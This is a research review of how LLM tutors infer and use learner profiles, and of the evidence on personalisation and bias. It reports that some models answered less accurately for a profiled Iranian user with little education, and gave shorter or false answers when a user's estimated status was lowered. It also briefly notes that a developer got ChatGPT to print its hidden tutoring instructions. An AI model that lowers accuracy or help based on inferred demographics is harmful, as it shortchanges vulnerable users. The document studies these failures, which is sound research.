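# Adapting AI Tutors to a Learner's Age, Nationality and Mathematical Ability: Evidence and Risks of Bias

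## How an LLM tutor learns about a student and changes its answer

An LLM tutor is a teaching program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes the replies. A student types a question or an attempt at a problem, and the program answers with an explanation, a hint or another question. Developers promote these tutors largely for personalisation, which means changing what or how the tutor teaches based on information about the student. That information varies in quality. When a student adds two fractions incorrectly, the working is demonstrated knowledge, meaning evidence of what that student can and cannot do. If the tutor is given only the fact that the student is twelve, or Brazilian, or a girl, any skill level it sets from that label is assumed ability, with no evidence from the student's work.

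*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of LLMs in education, describes how an LLM produces a reply. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, including textbooks, essays and online forums. The model then builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting a likely next token from all the text before it. So the usual way to make a model teach two students differently is to give it different text before it replies.

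### One reply from start to finish

In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a test of how well LLMs teach, the model first receives instructions covering the tutor's persona, the student's profile and the learning objectives. It then receives the conversation so far and writes its turn.

Eedi is a mathematics platform that many British secondary schools use. In May and June 2025, Eedi and Google tested LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, with students aged 13 to 15. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), their report on the trial, includes the tutor's standing instructions in full, with a sample student called Rose. Rose, who is in Year 9, has to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2 and picks a wrong option instead of 16.

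The platform now fills in a template with Rose's first name, the question, the option Rose chose, an explanation of the error, the year group and a predicted quiz score of 86%. Eedi's question writers tie every wrong option to a common misconception, so a student's wrong answer indicates which one the student may have. In the template's fixed text, the developer instructs LearnLM to write short sentences, ask one question at a time, use British units and avoid giving the answer away. The developer also specifies a "clipped, Socratic style", meaning that the tutor teaches by asking questions. LearnLM drafts a message from the completed template. In the trial, a human tutor read each draft and could approve, edit or replace it before Rose saw it.

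Two lines of the template explicitly adapt the answer to the student. The first depends on the year group. For Year 9, the model must "discuss more abstract ideas and build logical arguments", while Year 10 calls for nuanced language and critical thinking. The second depends on the predicted score, which is divided into four bands. At 80% or above, the model should help with more advanced concepts, and below 50% it should use "brief, simple language". Rose has just got a substitution question wrong, but both lines push the model towards harder material. A separate line requires the tutor to address the misconception, and the template sets no order of priority among the three.

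*Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes a programming tutor that sends the model the student's message and, depending on a setting, the task and the code the student is currently editing, so that it can adapt its answer to the work in progress. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) uses separate components to choose the teaching move. The model that writes the reply receives their decisions with a short summary of the skill, the estimated mastery and the number of attempts. The model only phrases the result, in at most 120 tokens. A developer can then inspect the teaching decision separately from the wording, which is much harder when one model does everything.

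### Four routes into the learner profile

The learner profile is the information about a student that the tutor holds or infers and uses when it replies. The simplest source of this information is the student. Li, Morley and Zaki (2025), in *Mind the Knowledge Gap*, give a typical opening: "I am a Year 7 student, can you help me with…?" The tutor then pitches its answer at a general idea of a Year 7 student. Li and colleagues point out that students also hold idiosyncratic ideas that research has never catalogued, and the tutor cannot infer these from a year group.

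Some tutors learn a student's level by asking. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a tutoring setting in ChatGPT that runs on custom instructions and sets the level from questions about skill and from memory of earlier chats. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) got the model to print those instructions, and several attempts produced the same text. The model should ask for the user's goals or grade level if it doesn't know them, and if the user doesn't answer, it should aim its explanations at a 10th grade student, roughly 15 or 16 years old. This default assumes a level of ability, so a 13-year-old who ignores the question gets explanations meant for someone older.

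A school or platform can also supply the profile, as Eedi does with the student's year group and predicted score. The quality of a supplied profile depends on how well software can estimate a student's knowledge from their answers.

The third way for a tutor to learn about a student is through stored memory. LearnLM had none in the Eedi trial, and one supervising tutor missed being able to greet a student returning for more help. Khan Academy's *New! Personalized AI Learning with Khanmigo Interests* describes a feature that identifies a student's interests from past chats, saves them and uses them in later sessions. Students opt in and can view, edit or delete the saved interests.

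Memory can hold more than hobbies, which are fairly harmless. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed a short biography before multiple-choice questions, a set-up they compare to ChatGPT's memory. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, answered 95.6% of school science questions correctly with no biography, but 69.3% of the same questions when the biography described an Iranian with little education. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, from 96.2% to 95.4%. A profile can evidently affect whether an answer is right as well as how it sounds, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

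Lastly, the model can infer traits that no one has stated from a name, spelling or writing style. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites work in which LLMs predicted nationality from names far better than earlier neural networks because of general knowledge learned in training. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) measured how often two current models assigned 2,000 US voters to a demographic group, and how often they were right. Given only a first name, which is what Eedi's template contains, Claude Haiku labelled 9.9% of the voters and got 96.0% of those right, while Gemini labelled 56.7% and got 70.2% of those right. With full names, the share labelled rose to 53.8% for Claude Haiku and 91.7% for Gemini.

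Gemini made errors more often for some groups than for others. It was correct for only 43.1% of the Black voters it labelled from a first name. The researchers explicitly asked for a classification, which a tutor's instructions are unlikely to do, so these figures measure how much Gemini can infer from a name, not how a tutor would use that information.

### What models infer without a request

Researchers have looked for such inferences inside the models. As an LLM processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. They had LLMs role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, added a sentence such as "I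 think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, and read the activations at that point. On conversations held back from training, the best probes picked the right category 94% to 98% of the time.

They then tried the system on 19 real people. After six turns of ordinary conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

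Chen and colleagues also changed the chatbot's internal estimate of the user to see how its answers changed. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but when the estimate was set to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. One participant found that changing the estimated education level or socioeconomic status made answers much shorter. This would matter a lot in a tutor, because a student may need the steps that a shorter answer leaves out.

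The probe accuracies are weaker evidence than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier only on short strings of text from the same conversations, with no access to the model's activations, and it scored 92% to 98%. The role-played users had revealed the probed traits in what they wrote, so a high probe score could neither establish nor rule out an internal estimate. Garg's objection does not apply to the experiments in which Chen and colleagues altered the activations and the answers changed, and those experiments are now the main evidence for such an estimate.

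Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already controlled exactly which cues appeared by writing the users' side of 14,000 conversations from templates. Simulated users asked three open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing friends, and some of the topics were stereotypically associated with a demographic group. After conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 classed the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. Even when users stated their gender, probes on Llama 3.1 showed the wrong one in up to 38.6% of cases where the topics clashed with it. On neutral topics, Llama's and Gemma's estimates of the user's age drifted towards "child".

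When the simulated user asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Asking a tutor is therefore a poor way to find out what it has assumed about a student.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on explicit statements of identity worked almost perfectly on such statements but badly on natural conversations. For Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.99 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Their own method uses real chats. After each chat, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They call these probabilities the model's belief, which may not match who the user is.

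They then compressed the activations into 128 numbers, and trained the compression so that a second copy of the model, which had not seen the chat, would give the same answers when given those numbers. Editing the numbers changed the targeted answer about the user 78% of the time in Llama 3.1, compared with 21% for the same kind of edit on the raw activations. Edits to one trait also shifted answers about other traits 37% of the time, so the numbers do not fully separate the traits.

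The experiments are good evidence that chat models form estimates of their users and that these estimates can steer replies. But all three teams studied general conversation, using open models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the experiments do not show whether a tutor teaches fractions differently because of such an estimate. Audits test this by changing only the description of the student and comparing the replies.

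### What changes in the reply: a worked example

Li and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question that asks for 1/4 + 1/3 and offers 2/7, 7/12 and 2/12. The right answer is 7/12, because 1/4 is 3/12 and 1/3 is 4/12. A student who picks 2/7 has almost certainly added the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together. The tutor can point this out, explain that the fractions need a common denominator, and ask for the least common denominator of 4 and 3. If a student picks 7/12, Li and colleagues would have the tutor ask for the steps, in case the answer was a guess. They give no follow-up for 2/12, but a student who picks it probably found the common denominator and forgot to convert the top numbers, and so needs different help from the student who picked 2/7.

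A tutor can adjust at least six things in its reply to this sum. The wordings below are invented illustrations.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level | "Convert both fractions to a common denominator." | "The bottom numbers have to match first." |
| Worked steps | 3/12 + 4/12 = 7/12 | Each conversion on its own line, with the multiplication shown |
| Difficulty | Next problem: 1/2 + 1/4 | Next problem: 2/5 + 3/7 |
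| Examples | Slices of a pizza | Minutes of a football match |
| Tone | Brisk and plain | Chatty, with emojis |
| Amount of help | "What number do 4 and 3 both divide into?" | The complete solution |

It is hard to set the right amount of help. In the Eedi trial, 44.3% of the supervising tutors' edits to LearnLM's drafts adjusted the pace, often because the questions had continued after the student lost patience. Another 19.5% adjusted persona or tone.

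Li and colleagues also gave the same sum to a popular chatbot and asked it to explain the answer to a girl and to a boy. It used a chocolate bar for the girl and a pizza for the boy. When asked why, it said it had been looking for relatable examples and that the choice could come across as a stereotype. This was a single informal try with a general chatbot, and LLMs often give different answers to the same request, so it can't establish a pattern. Li and colleagues offer it only as a reason for systematic testing. Neither food makes the arithmetic harder. But while a tutor can use the wrong answer 2/7 to decide which step to teach next, knowing that a student is a girl gives it no information about her grasp of fractions.

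### How to tell whether adaptation helps

A tutor can adapt in all these ways without teaching any better. The standard test is a randomised trial, which assigns students to conditions by chance. Suppose 200 students are preparing for an exam. Sixty are keen and would score 75 without a tutor, and the other 140 would score 55. If only the keen students sign up, the tutor's users will beat everyone else by 20 points even if the tutor is useless. If researchers instead assign 100 students to each group at random, each group will contain about 30 keen students and would average about 61 without a tutor. A clear gap in exam scores would then suggest that the tutor made a difference. Random groups still differ somewhat, which is why small trials have wide margins of error.

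To compare results across different exams, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. The result is called the effect size. If the tutored group averages 65, the other group averages 61 and the SD is 16, the effect size is 4/16, or 0.25 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. On an exam with an SD of 8, the same four points would be an effect of 0.5 SD.

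Eedi randomly assigned 165 students to either pre-written hints or live tutoring, then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or supervised LearnLM. Researchers can use this design to compare tutoring with hints and LearnLM with human tutors, but they cannot isolate the effect of the lines about year group and predicted score, because LearnLM's template always included them. To test personalisation, both groups would need the same tutor, with the learner profile included for only one group.

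## Mathematical ability: what a student has shown and what a tutor assumes

Eedi's template represents Rose's mathematical ability with one number, a predicted quiz score of 86%. But people use "ability" to mean at least four different things, and a tutor can get good evidence about only some of them.

### Four meanings of ability

In its narrowest sense, mathematical ability is knowledge of a particular skill, such as adding fractions with different denominators. A tutor gets evidence of this every time the student tries a problem that needs the skill. A broader meaning is general attainment, which is how well a student does across the whole subject, usually expressed as a grade or a test average. A tutor can calculate it from enough answers, or a school can supply it. But two students who both score 50% may have missed entirely different questions, and the average doesn't show this.

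Speed of learning is how much a student improves with a given amount of practice. A tutor cannot estimate it from a single answer. Even after several attempts the estimate is uncertain, because a student who seems to learn percentages very quickly may have studied them last year.

Some people also use "ability" to mean a fixed talent for mathematics. A tutor can't observe this because it receives only the student's answers and messages, and a student who missed a term of school can produce the same ones as a student who supposedly lacks talent. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) treats what a student knows as a position on a path, which teaching changes. "Weak at maths" could refer to any of the four meanings, and an LLM that receives only those words can't determine which one is meant.

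### Why the right help depends on prior knowledge

The case for adapting a tutor to its students is strongest when it adapts to their knowledge of the skill it is teaching. Take worked examples, which are problems with every step of the solution written out. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* pooled 181 results from 55 studies and found that worked examples improved mathematics performance by an average of 0.48 SD. Starting with a worked example is therefore a reasonable default when a developer knows nothing about the students.

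That average doesn't hold for every student. Detailed guidance helps novices, but it helps less as students learn more and can eventually get in their way, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a little new information at a time. A novice who tackles an unfamiliar equation alone has to search for a method while trying to learn it, and a worked example removes the need to search. But if a student already knows the method, a worked example gives them unnecessary steps to read and match to their own way of working.

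The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of a specific task. So a 13-year-old can be an expert at expanding brackets and a novice at factorising.

*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment on coordinate geometry that compared worked examples with practice problems. Students with little knowledge of the topic did significantly better on the final test after worked examples than after practice problems. Among students who knew more, there was no significant difference.

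*One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers, reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod that did find harm for some students. It covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. With high support rather than low, students with little prior knowledge learned more, by 0.505 SD, and students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less, by 0.428 SD. The two effects are similar in size, so giving every student high support isn't a safe default for a tutor.

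The effect was strongest in higher education, and few studies came from primary schools, so the figures are a weaker guide to teaching a ten-year-old. The results also can't justify any exact cut-off, such as the ones at 50% and 80% in Eedi's template, because prior knowledge has no natural dividing line between low and high.

Expertise reversal is one of the better results of a mostly disappointing search for aptitude-treatment interactions, in which one teaching method works better for students with a certain trait and another works better for students without it. Psychologists began this search in the mid-1960s. Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed the research in the 1970s and concluded that such interactions exist, but that few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching.

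Later reviewers found that a teaching method that works for one type of student usually works for others too. Prior knowledge is the main exception. The best-known failed attempt to match teaching to a type of student is learning styles, the theory that "visual learners" need visual teaching, which Learning & the Brain describes as thoroughly debunked. A developer who wants a tutor to adapt to a trait other than prior knowledge should expect the adaptation to make no difference until a trial shows otherwise.

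### Estimating a skill from answers

To adapt to prior knowledge, a tutor first has to estimate it. Knowledge tracing, as *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, models the probability that a student has mastered a skill, using the student's past answers. Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in the 1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. For each skill, the program keeps an estimate, p, of the probability that the student knows it. It also uses three fixed numbers:

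- The slip rate, s, is the chance that a student who knows the skill gets a problem wrong anyway.
- The guess rate, g, is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill gets it right.
- The learning rate, t, is the chance that a student who didn't know the skill learns it while doing the problem.

After a right answer, the program calculates a new estimate, q:

q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

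After a wrong answer, the formula is:

q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

In both cases, the program then allows for learning:

new p = q + (1 − q)t

Suppose p is 0.5, the slip rate is 0.1, the guess rate is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Of 100 such students, 50 know the skill, and 45 of them answer correctly while 5 slip. Of the 50 who don't know it, 10 guess correctly and 40 get it wrong. Students who know the skill therefore give 45 of the 55 right answers and 5 of the 45 wrong ones, so p becomes 0.82 after a right answer and 0.11 after a wrong one. The learning step then raises p by a tenth of its distance from 1.

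| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimate after the answer | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Estimate after the learning step | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Chance of getting the next problem right | 0.79 | 0.34 |

The last row is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g, where p is the new estimate. A second right answer would raise the estimate to 0.96, just above 0.95, a common threshold for mastery. Developers usually fit the starting estimate and the three rates to earlier students' answers, so the program starts with a group average and updates it with each of the student's answers.

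By contrast, an LLM tutor that receives only the sentence "This student is weak at maths" can't use it to choose between reteaching fractions and negative numbers, because the sentence names no skill. The tutor also gets no rule for how much to revise this description when the student answers correctly.

A knowledge-tracing program can also start with a low estimate of a student's ability. If a developer set the first estimate at 0.2 instead of 0.5, three right answers in a row would raise it to 0.58, 0.87 and 0.97. The low start means a capable student has to solve one extra problem. By contrast, the label "weak at maths" stays in the LLM's instructions however many right answers the student gives, unless someone edits it. The LLM also receives those answers in the conversation, and a good model may well give them more weight than the label, but this isn't guaranteed.

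A longer memory would need extra software. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) points out that an LLM tutor on its own keeps no lasting record of which skills a student has mastered and which misconceptions remain. The tutor's replies can also change a lot with the exact wording of its instructions.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call Bayesian knowledge tracing a very coarse approximation because it reduces each attempt to right or wrong and each skill to learned or unlearned. They built a tutor for a Python course in Taipei, where students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a typing error. With the numbers above, an unbroken run of wrong answers would keep the estimate at about 0.11, however much the student was learning.

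Chung and colleagues instead estimate three things for each student in each module: the starting level, the speed of learning, and the highest level the student would reach after solving every problem. An LLM judges how many of the student's attempts were serious and how good the conversation with the chatbot was. The program keeps many possible combinations of values for the three and reweights them as this evidence arrives. The highest level applies to one module and changes with the student's work, so it is not a measure of fixed talent.

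### Whether LLMs use what a student has shown

A good estimate helps only if it affects the reply the model writes. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested this with 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with a parent's help. They gave three models the full situation and prompted them to suggest what to say to the child. Then they removed one piece of information at a time, such as the child's errors or the skills needed for the current step, and measured how much the meaning of the suggestions changed.

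The only significant change in the 15 comparisons was in Llama3-70B, an open model from 2024, which responded to the child's errors. None of the models responded significantly to the list of skills.

This result is weaker evidence than it first looks, both for and against adaptation. Borchers and Shou estimated how much replies differ by chance by shuffling together the replies to all 75 situations. A missing error therefore counted only if it changed the reply more than moving to a different situation typically would, so the test could easily overlook modest adaptation. The one significant result in 15 could also be due to chance.

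Newer models do much better on a more exact test. In *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, Steiner and Hochweber (2026) gave six models from September 2026 a list of tasks on linear functions and told them which tasks a student had mastered. The models had to name every task that the student was ready for and no others. For example, finding a line's equation from its graph requires finding its slope and intercept, so a student who can find only the slope is ready for the intercept but not yet for the equation.

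When given only descriptions of the tasks, the models recommended exactly the right set of next tasks 61.3% of the time. On average, about a fifth of the tasks they recommended were not valid next steps. Asking them to work out the prerequisites first raised accuracy only to 62.8%. When the researchers supplied the prerequisites, accuracy rose to 96.3%, and three of the models made no errors. The change was largest on tasks about slope, where accuracy rose from 36.4% with descriptions alone to 98.5%.

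So current models can use a list of mastered skills well when they also have a map of the curriculum. Some of their "errors" without a map may have been reasonable, because prerequisites partly reflect the order in which a particular school teaches topics. As Steiner and Hochweber acknowledge, a short conventional program can calculate the right set perfectly from the same map, so it would make more sense to let that program choose the task and have the LLM explain it.

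Even an accurate description of a student causes problems if it is never updated. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz invented 2,000 learner cases and asked a leading model to plan five activities for each. They scored every teaching choice from −1 to +1 by how well it suited the learner described at the start. Then they trained an open model to score higher on the cases where the leading model had done worst. The average score on those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but blind ratings by 31 trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

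The trained model had found the single best choice for the learner described and repeated it in all five activities. A beginner who needs directive guidance in the first activity should need less by the fifth, but every activity was scored as if the learner were still a beginner.

### Whether LLMs can tell why an answer is wrong

Brown and Burton showed with BUGGY, an early diagnostic program, that arithmetic mistakes follow systematic patterns. A student who writes 52 − 38 = 26 probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. More practice won't fix the error, because the student would be practising the wrong rule.

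LLMs did poorly at this kind of diagnosis at first. *MalruleLib* (2026) cites a 2024 test of 807 questions on which models were much worse at identifying the misconception behind a wrong answer than at identifying the reasoning behind a right one. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) cites work in which LLMs inferred misconceptions better than simple methods but worse than programs that model misconceptions explicitly.

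The best recent evidence comes from *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), which examined 100 moments when a student made an error in a real online session with a human tutor. Two researchers assigned each error one of five causes, including a conceptual gap (a wrong mathematical idea) and a procedural slip (a sound method with a mistake in carrying it out), or marked it as impossible to diagnose. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 did the same from the transcripts.

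The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models showed moderate agreement with the final human labels, with kappas of 0.52 to 0.60. The task is hard for people too, since the two researchers reached only 0.59 with each other before they discussed their disagreements.

Whatever the true cause of a student's difficulty, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose a conceptual gap. They did this for 61% of procedural slips, though the sample had only six, and for 35% of the moments that the researchers had found impossible to diagnose. In one of these moments, a student was partway through a division when the transcript became unclear, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. Agreement was much higher between models (0.76 to 0.78) than between the models and the researchers, so a developer can't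 catch this error by checking with a second model.

A tutor with this habit would respond to one careless mistake by reteaching ideas that the student already understands. According to the expertise reversal research, such unneeded support can hinder learning.

Choosing a specific misconception is harder still. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models to pick the right misconception from a list of 55, and the best model scored 54.5%. The model that was best at telling right answers from wrong ones, on data with both, was the worst at identifying the misconception.

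Lee and colleagues then tested whether a diagnosis affects the tutoring. Another LLM played a student who worked with each tutor and then tried a new problem. The student solved it in 76.6% of cases when the tutor had the correct diagnosis, 78.5% when it had none and 80.8% when the researchers had deliberately given it a wrong one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The experiment shows that a developer can't assume a small model uses a diagnosis just because it is in the instructions. It doesn't show that diagnosis is useless. The tutors may have ignored the label, or the simulated student may have recovered after any sensible explanation, which a confused child might not. The success rates also depend heavily on the marking. In another experiment in the same study, one set of conversations was marked two ways, and the success rate was 42.1% when software looked for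 the exact answer and 81.3% when an LLM judged the student's understanding.

### Three hard cases

Rose's question, 2r² − 4r with r = −2, works out as 8 + 8 = 16. Suppose a strong student with one gap, whose predicted score is 86%, answers 0. She may think (−2)² is −4, which gives −8 + 8. Or she may square correctly but think −4 × −2 is −8, which gives 8 − 8. The tutor can distinguish these explanations by asking "What is (−2)²?", but not by looking at her predicted score.

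She may be a novice at this one skill, so a worked example could suit her well despite her high score. A program that tracks each skill separately would lower its estimate of her ability to substitute negative numbers and leave its estimates of her other skills unchanged.

A right answer from a wrong method is harder to catch. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and crossing out both nines in 19/95 also gives the correct answer, 1/5. With the numbers used earlier, Bayesian knowledge tracing would now estimate a 0.96 probability that this student can simplify fractions. The guess rate accounts for occasional luck, but not for a wrong rule that keeps working on the problems the tutor happens to set.

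An LLM tutor has an advantage here because it can ask how a student got an answer and read the explanation. Li and colleagues recommend asking even when the answer is correct. The tutor can also ask the student to simplify 13/39, where crossing out the threes gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

A model checking for bad methods may find them in good work. When Lee and colleagues showed their five small models the whole conversation instead of just the student's last response, the models recognised 20.2% of correct responses as correct, down from 44.4%. A model could easily tell a student that an unusual but valid method is wrong.

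When a student says "I'm bad at maths", the tutor learns mostly about the student's confidence or past marks, not which skills are weak. The tutor can offer encouragement and slow down while still setting the problem it had planned. If the student adds 1/4 and 1/3 correctly and explains why the denominators have to match, the tutor has good evidence that the statement doesn't hold for fractions. If the tutor immediately switches to easier problems, the student has no chance to provide that evidence.

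A tutor's mistakes may also lead students to believe they are bad at maths. One of the three teachers interviewed by Cohn and colleagues worried that this would happen to students who repeatedly get the wrong kind of correction, even for a simple slip. The researchers didn't measure students' confidence, so nobody knows how often this happens.

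## Whether adapting to a student's knowledge improves learning: the trials

Most trials of LLM tutors compare students who have the tutor with students who don't. If the tutored students learn more, the reason may be personalisation, but it may also be more practice, faster feedback or explanations that would have helped anyone. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical tutor that doesn't adapt can show what personalisation adds.

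Few trials compare teaching that adapts to a student's knowledge with similar teaching that doesn't. A 2026 Stanford review found only 20 high-quality causal studies among more than 800 papers on AI in schools, according to *Launched*, Eedi's post about its latest trial. Chung and colleagues looked at earlier experiments on adapting the order of practice problems and found that most changed several things at once or used a weak comparison.

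Many experiments are also too small. In a meta-analysis of 51 ChatGPT studies that Chung's team cites, the typical group had about 36 students. A trial with groups of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.66 SD or larger. For comparison, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD.

### Adaptive practice in a Python course

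The best direct test comes from the programming course in Taipei, where Chung and colleagues estimated each student's starting level, speed of learning and highest level in every module. The course ran from January to June 2025 in ten high schools and led to a certificate that students could use in college applications.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. One group worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, which is common practice. For the other group, a program chose the difficulty of each problem. Both groups had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a substantial effort. To pass each module, every student also had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems.

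To choose a problem, the program simulates many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty and predicts how well this particular student would perform at the end of each. It sets the first problem from the best sequence, then runs new simulations once the student has solved it. For a student who is struggling with loops, the best sequence might be two medium problems and then a hard one, so the program sets a medium problem. If the student solves it easily, the program may set a hard problem next instead of a second medium one.

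In the conversations the LLM rates, one student asked what a variable in the code represented and how two commands differed, while another asked for a hint and then for the answer. The LLM rates the first kind of conversation more highly. It also distinguishes real changes to the code from cosmetic ones, such as extra spaces.

The first estimate in each module is based on weaker evidence. A model trained on pilot-study data produces it using a survey and, where possible, the student's work in earlier modules. The pre-course survey asked about demographics and parents' education as well as Python experience, so the first estimate may partly reflect ability assumed from the student's background. The program then revises the estimate as the student works.

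Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those given the adaptive order scored 0.156 SD higher, or 0.150 SD after adjustment for background, school and year group. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

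The researchers equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, using an estimate that students in high-performing countries gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD per school year. This is hard to take literally because the course lasted five months and the two groups differed only in the choice of practice problems.

The gains were not evenly spread:

| Students | Effect of the adaptive order (SD) | p-value |
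|---|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Students with some Python skill | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the adaptive order made no difference. The table gives fairly good evidence that beginners gained, but weaker evidence that they gained more than experienced students. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that if the order helped both groups equally, a gap this wide would appear about one time in eight. If the order helped both types of school equally, a gap as wide as the one between them would appear even more often.

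### Why the adaptive order may have worked

Chung and colleagues used a mediation analysis to investigate why the adaptive order helped. This method splits the total effect into a part that passes through another variable, here the time a student spent on the platform, and a part that doesn't. Roughly, they estimated how much the adaptive order increased students' time and how much exam scores rose with time among otherwise similar students, then multiplied the two to get the first part. The part that passed through time was 0.185 SD, and the rest was −0.030 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. An analysis of the number of attempts gave almost the same result. If these estimates are right, the adaptive order helped because students worked on their problems for longer.

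The link between time and scores is the weak point, because nobody randomly assigned how long students worked, and keen students tend both to work longer and to do better in exams. The researchers calculate that a moderate influence from unmeasured factors like keenness would remove the result.

Students with the adaptive order may also have spent more time because their problems were harder on average, and harder problems take longer. They completed about the same number of problems as the other students. If difficulty alone produced the gain, a harder fixed sequence would have worked just as well without personalisation.

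Chung's team argues that harder problems did not cause the gains, citing the pilot study, which set difficulty at random. In the pilot, harder problems helped students with Python experience but not beginners. That analysis included only 28 students, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the main trial also supports the argument. If harder problems had caused the gains, experienced students should have gained the most, but they gained almost nothing.

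A future trial could settle the matter by giving each comparison student the exact sequence of problems the program had chosen for another student. Both groups would then face equally hard problems, but only one would get problems chosen for its own students.

The result may not carry over to mathematics. A student writing a program produces several drafts, so a tutor gets much more evidence from each problem than from a multiple-choice answer about fractions. A student with a wrong idea about fractions may also need a different explanation, but the Taipei program adjusted only the difficulty of the problems. The chatbot explained things the same way to both groups, so the trial provides no evidence on whether an LLM should adapt its explanations to a student.

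The students were also unusual. The Hechinger Report points out that all of them had volunteered for an optional course, and that many were highly motivated, had highly educated parents and already knew some programming. It isn't clear that the same approach would work for students who are behind at school and don't want to be there.

### Direct tests in mathematics

One of the simplest ways to adapt to a student's knowledge is a mastery rule, which keeps students on a topic until they show they can do it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested one on NUMI, a maths practice platform, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Under the rule, students had to watch at least a minute of a teaching video and then answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Other students could skip the video and move on much more freely.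 About a week later, students took a short test on topics they had practised and some they hadn't.

Among students without AI help, the rule raised the share who got three answers right in a row on the first practice exercise by 28.7 percentage points. But it had almost no effect on the test a week later.

In the practice records for the first exercise, the rule led students to complete 4.62 more questions on average but get only 1.23 more right, so roughly three-quarters of the extra answers were wrong. This may be why the rule didn't improve learning. Students can also get three in a row right by luck, or by getting used to one type of question. The trial shows that a tutor can follow a sensible-looking rule about what students know without teaching them more. But the practice lasted a single lesson, so the result is little evidence about mastery rules that a school applies all year.

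The researchers also randomly gave half the students an AI tutor. When these students made a mistake, the tutor took them through the problem step by step, while the others saw a fixed worked solution. This is a much closer comparison than one between a tutor and no tutor, but it can't separate the effect of help that could respond to the individual student from the effect of making students do something at each step instead of just reading.

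Under the mastery rule, students with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely than students without it to get the next question right after a mistake, but they took 2.88 minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. On the later test, 40.2% of them correctly answered the question matching the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of students without AI. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that any gain came from the practice. Without the mastery rule, AI had almost no effect on test results.

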